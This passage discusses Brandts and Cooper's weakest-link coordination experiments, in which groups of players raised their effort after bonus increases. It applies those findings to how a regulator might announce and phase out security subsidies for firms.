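Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A change would do you good*, studied how groups recover from low effort. Players acted as employees of an imaginary firm whose output depended on the lowest effort among them. The bonus for raising that effort was small at first, and effort typically fell. The experimenters then raised the bonus by different amounts in different groups.

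Raising the payment increased effort, but large increases worked no better than small ones. This is surprising if players weigh the reward against their doubts about the others, because a larger increase should then help much more. With four players and an effort cost of 5, as in Brandts and Cooper's feedback experiment, raising the payment from 6 to 8 lowers the confidence that a player needs in each of the others from 94% to 85%, while raising the payment to 14 lowers it to 71%.

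Perhaps the size of the bonus mattered less than the fact that it changed. Brandts (2009), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*, explains that a group in this position improves only if its members change their behaviour together. A rise that everyone sees at once gives them an occasion to do so. If so, a modest subsidy for security spending might work better when a regulator announces it to all firms together than when each firm hears of it separately.

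Brandts and Cooper also found that cutting the bonus again had little effect once players had reached a higher effort, so a temporary subsidy could be enough. In the Texas experiment, however, most players dropped to the lowest effort soon after free effort became costly again. Brandts and Cooper's firms had only four employees, so a player in the much larger Texas groups had to trust far more people when the incentive disappeared. Going from free to costly effort may also have been a greater shock than a cut in the bonus. For a large group, it would be safer to reduce a subsidy in steps and check the lowest level of protection after each one.
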